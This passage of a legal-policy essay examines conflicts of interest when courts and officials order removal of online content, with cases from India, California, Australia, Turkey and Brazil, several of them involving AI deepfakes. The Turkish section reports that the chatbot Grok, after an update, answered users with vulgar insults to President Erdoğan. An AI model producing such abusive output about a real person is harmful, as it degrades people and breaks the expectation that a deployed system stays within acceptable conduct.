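The judges had no apparent interest of their own to protect, and they acted quickly, within two days, but the hearing was thin. SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi*, a legal publisher's summary, lists lawyers for the petitioner, the Election Commission, and the national and state governments, but none for Congress. The judges also told the petitioner to give the court and the other parties the clip on a pen drive, which suggests they did not yet have a copy. They reasoned that the video appeared to humiliate "a sizeable class of persons". The summary doesn't explain how a sketch about one politician and his mother did that, a question a lawyer for Congress would surely have raised.

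The judges called their view provisional and set the next hearing for 15 October. According to The Pioneer's *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video* (2025), the government's lawyer said the video would stay withdrawn until then. Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi’s Mother* (2025) reports that the party deleted it. A provisional order can therefore have the same effect as a final one, since a campaign video has little value a month later.

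Courts elsewhere in India have acted as quickly for companies. On 17 December 2025, the Congress party posted a deepfake of a conversation between Modi and the industrialist Gautam Adani. The next day, a civil judge in Ahmedabad ordered the party and four of its leaders to remove it, in a defamation suit by Adani Enterprises, according to The Hitavada's *Gujarat court orders Cong to remove deepfake video of Modi and Adani* (2025). A company has a better claim to a reputation than a ministry does, and a realistic fake can make its chairman appear to say things he never said. Even so, one day leaves little time to find out whether viewers thought the conversation was real.

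A court issuing an urgent order can remove some of the posts a complainant lists and leave others up. In June 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled on posts about Raghav Chadha, a member of the national parliament. According to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Delhi High Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Content* (2026), the court ordered the removal of some AI posts as defamatory and left others up as legitimate criticism. If the summary is accurate, the judge refused to remove posts that were merely annoying, which an official with a stake in the outcome has the least reason to do.

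### Election officials as claimants in California

Two California laws from September 2024 let election officials challenge deceptive AI content about themselves without giving them the power to rule on it. AB 2839 let candidates, election officials and people who received a deceptive AI item ask a court to stop its distribution around an election. It covered fakes of candidates, as well as fakes of election officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content after a report, and let officials sue a platform that did not respond.

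Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, challenged the laws. He had published a parody advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy for president. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had said that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill banning it. John Mendez, a federal judge, suspended most of AB 2839 about two weeks after Newsom signed it. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and that AB 2839 violated the constitutional right to free speech.

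AB 2839 allowed parody only with a disclaimer in text as large as the largest other text in the video, which Kohls said would fill his whole screen. Mendez thought that the law covered far more than fakes that cause real harm and that people could answer deceptive speech with more speech. Requiring election officials to go to a judge solves the conflict of interest, but the standard the judge applies can still be too broad. The design might survive a court challenge with a narrower standard, such as one limited to false statements about when and where people vote.

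### An Australian review, fifteen months later

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order a platform to remove abuse of an adult without first going to court. In March 2024 the Commissioner ordered X to remove a post by Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner against medical treatment for transgender children. In it, Elston attacked the appointment of Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man, to a World Health Organization expert panel and called Cook a woman. X blocked the post in Australia, and both X and Elston applied for a review.

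On 1 July 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace an official's decision with its own, cancelled the notice. The law allowed such a notice only if an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that Elston probably intended to cause Cook serious harm. The tribunal considered the post offensive but could not infer that intention, because it found that Elston regularly expressed the same views about other people.

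The case did not involve AI, and Elston had not attacked the Commissioner, so it is not evidence about conflicts of interest. It shows what later review can achieve in favourable conditions, with an independent tribunal, a speaker who took part and a wealthy platform on his side. Elston and X won after 15 months, during which Australians could not see the post on X, though the dispute gave it far more publicity than it would otherwise have had. Most people whose posts are removed or blocked have neither the lawyers nor the publicity, and those who appeal to Singapore's High Court against a minister's direction also have to comply while they wait for a ruling.

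### When a judge's signature proves little

In July 2025, after xAI updated Grok, the chatbot answered some Turkish users with vulgar insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court blocked access to the answers, about 50 posts according to news reports. Formally, this met the demand that someone other than the injured party should decide.

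The law the judge applied, however, favours the injured party. Insulting the president is a separate crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that giving a head of state this special protection is incompatible with freedom of expression, and told Turkey to change the law. Even a scrupulous judge would have had to apply a rule that treats insulting Erdoğan as a more serious offence than insulting an ordinary citizen.

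The judge's independence is also open to doubt. A 13-member council controls the appointment, promotion and discipline of Turkish judges. The president chooses four members directly and also appoints the justice minister, who chairs the council, and the deputy minister, who sits on it. Parliament, where the president's party and its allies have a majority, elects the other seven. In 2017 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, criticised the type of judge that handles most blocking requests. It found that these judges had too many cases to write proper reasons and that objections went to another judge of the same type. An independent judge might well have removed the crudest of Grok's answers, but this order doesn't show that.

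Some court orders used to get content removed are forged, so no judge has reviewed the claim. In 2021, Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, published a study of fraudulent takedowns, based largely on court orders that people had sent to Google and other companies to get web pages removed or hidden from search results. He found dozens of forgeries. Some people had changed the names and web addresses on a real order and kept the judge's signature. Others had invented the case.

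Volokh also found genuine orders in cases that nobody had really contested. A typical method was to sue a supposed author, file a statement in which that person confessed to the libel and agreed to its removal, and ask the judge to sign an order. The author might not exist, or might have written only a comment planted under a newspaper article to get the article itself hidden. The judge saw two sides in agreement and had no reason to look further, and the newspaper didn't know about the case.

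A company can detect most forgeries in minutes by looking up the case number with the court. Sham cases are harder to detect because the court file is real. Judges can help by asking for proof that the defendant exists and by notifying the publisher before signing. Nobody knows how common either fraud is, since Volokh could study only the orders that companies disclosed, and successful forgeries are hard to find. People also doubt whether official notices are genuine, as the SFLC.in petition over demands in the name of the Delhi Police shows, and there is usually no public file to check for these notices.

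### When the court is the injured party

Unlike a police force or ministry, a supreme court has no higher national court to hear its complaints. In March 2019 the president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, José Antonio Dias Toffoli, opened an inquiry into false news, slander and threats against the court's justices and their families, without a request from prosecutors. He relied on an internal rule about crimes committed on the court's premises. He also chose a fellow justice, Alexandre de Moraes, to lead the inquiry, although the court normally assigns cases by lot.

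A removal order followed within weeks. In April the magazine *Crusoé* reported that a businessman had told investigators that a nickname in his company's emails referred to Toffoli. Moraes ordered the magazine and a related news site to take the article down, calling it false. Journalists then established that the document they had cited was real, and Moraes lifted the order within the week. The court had therefore judged an accurate report about its own president to be false and ordered its removal, in an inquiry he had opened. AI played no part in this case, but an official could similarly mistake a genuine recording for an AI fake.

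The prosecutor general, Raquel Dodge, tried to close the inquiry, arguing that the constitution separates the roles of prosecutor and judge. Moraes refused. In June 2020 the full court upheld the inquiry by ten votes to one. The majority pointed to calls to close the court and threats to kill or imprison its members, and argued that the court may act in exceptional cases when the responsible authorities do not. The dissenter, Marco Aurélio Mello, objected that the victims had started the investigation and hand-picked the person in charge. The majority required that prosecutors be able to follow the inquiry and that defence lawyers have access to the evidence. It also excluded journalism and ordinary personal posts from the inquiry unless they were part of a financed campaign.

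The defenders were right about the danger. In January 2023 a crowd that rejected the presidential election result stormed the court's building and wrecked the courtroom. A court whose members fear for their lives cannot wait indefinitely for prosecutors who may be reluctant to act. But this is a much stronger reason to investigate threats, which are crimes whoever the target is, than to rule on whether a magazine told the truth about a justice. The doctrine of necessity doesn't justify such a ruling, because the justices could have sent the complaint about *Crusoé* to an ordinary civil judge, as any other Brazilian would have had to, or published a denial.

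*Mayberry* and *Kyprianou* dealt with insults to particular judges, whom other judges could replace. In Brazil, all the justices belonged to the injured institution, and those who ruled in 2020 were deciding on an inquiry meant to protect them. The limits they imposed were useful but came 15 months after the inquiry began, and no other Brazilian court could review whether Moraes kept to them.

#### Brazil's electoral court

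The Superior Electoral Court combines even more roles: it organises Brazil's elections, writes the detailed rules and judges the disputes. Three of its seven members also sit on the Supreme Federal Court. Moraes presided over the electoral court during the 2022 election while still leading the inquiry.

Ten days before the 2022 run-off, the electoral court adopted a rule against claims about the electoral process, including voting and counting, that were known to be untrue or were seriously out of context. Platforms had two hours to obey a removal order, or one hour starting the day before the vote. The court's president could extend an order to identical copies without a new case. A one-hour limit makes sense for false voting information, but the rule also covered accusations about the electronic voting machines, which the court itself runs.

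In 2024 the court banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, with loss of candidacy or office as the penalty, and required labels on other synthetic campaign material. The judges mostly have no stake of their own in these cases, since the fakes concern candidates. As in India, assessing how the court uses its powers would require separate counts of orders about candidates, voting information and the court's own conduct.

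#### A contempt petition in Delhi

A case in India raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, although nothing suggests that it involved AI. In June 2026 the bar association for lawyers who practise at the Delhi High Court asked the court to punish a man for contempt. He had posted videos accusing one of the court's sitting judges of corruption and collusion. On 8 June the court ordered the platforms to remove the videos within 24 hours, block his accounts until further notice and hand over his registration details within seven days (Delhi High Court, 2026).

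Two of the court's judges made the order, which does not name the judge accused in the videos. It records that nobody appeared for the accuser "despite service" of the papers, but the judges directed only at the end that he be given formal notice of the case, for a hearing on 9 July. Nobody defended the videos at the hearing, since lawyers for Meta, Google and LinkedIn promised to remove them at once and a government lawyer urged the judges to be stern. The judges acknowledged that a court should restrain a publication in the speaker's absence only if it is plainly malicious or false. They then found the videos scandalous on a "bare perusal", without discussing any evidence about whether the accusations were true.

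The parallel with Brazil is only partial. The Delhi judges did not start or investigate the case, and an accusation of murder and corruption against a named person could be seriously defamatory if untrue. But they ruled on an attack on their own court, and their order went further than the complaint required. It blocked the man's accounts, which affected everything else he had posted. Another Indian High Court called such blocking excessive the following month, in Madhavan Kutty's case. The order also covers future copies and "substantially similar" content, which platforms must remove within 24 hours of a notification from the court's Registrar General, its chief administrator. For later posts, an official of the court that was attacked therefore makes the first decision, and no judge has to see them.
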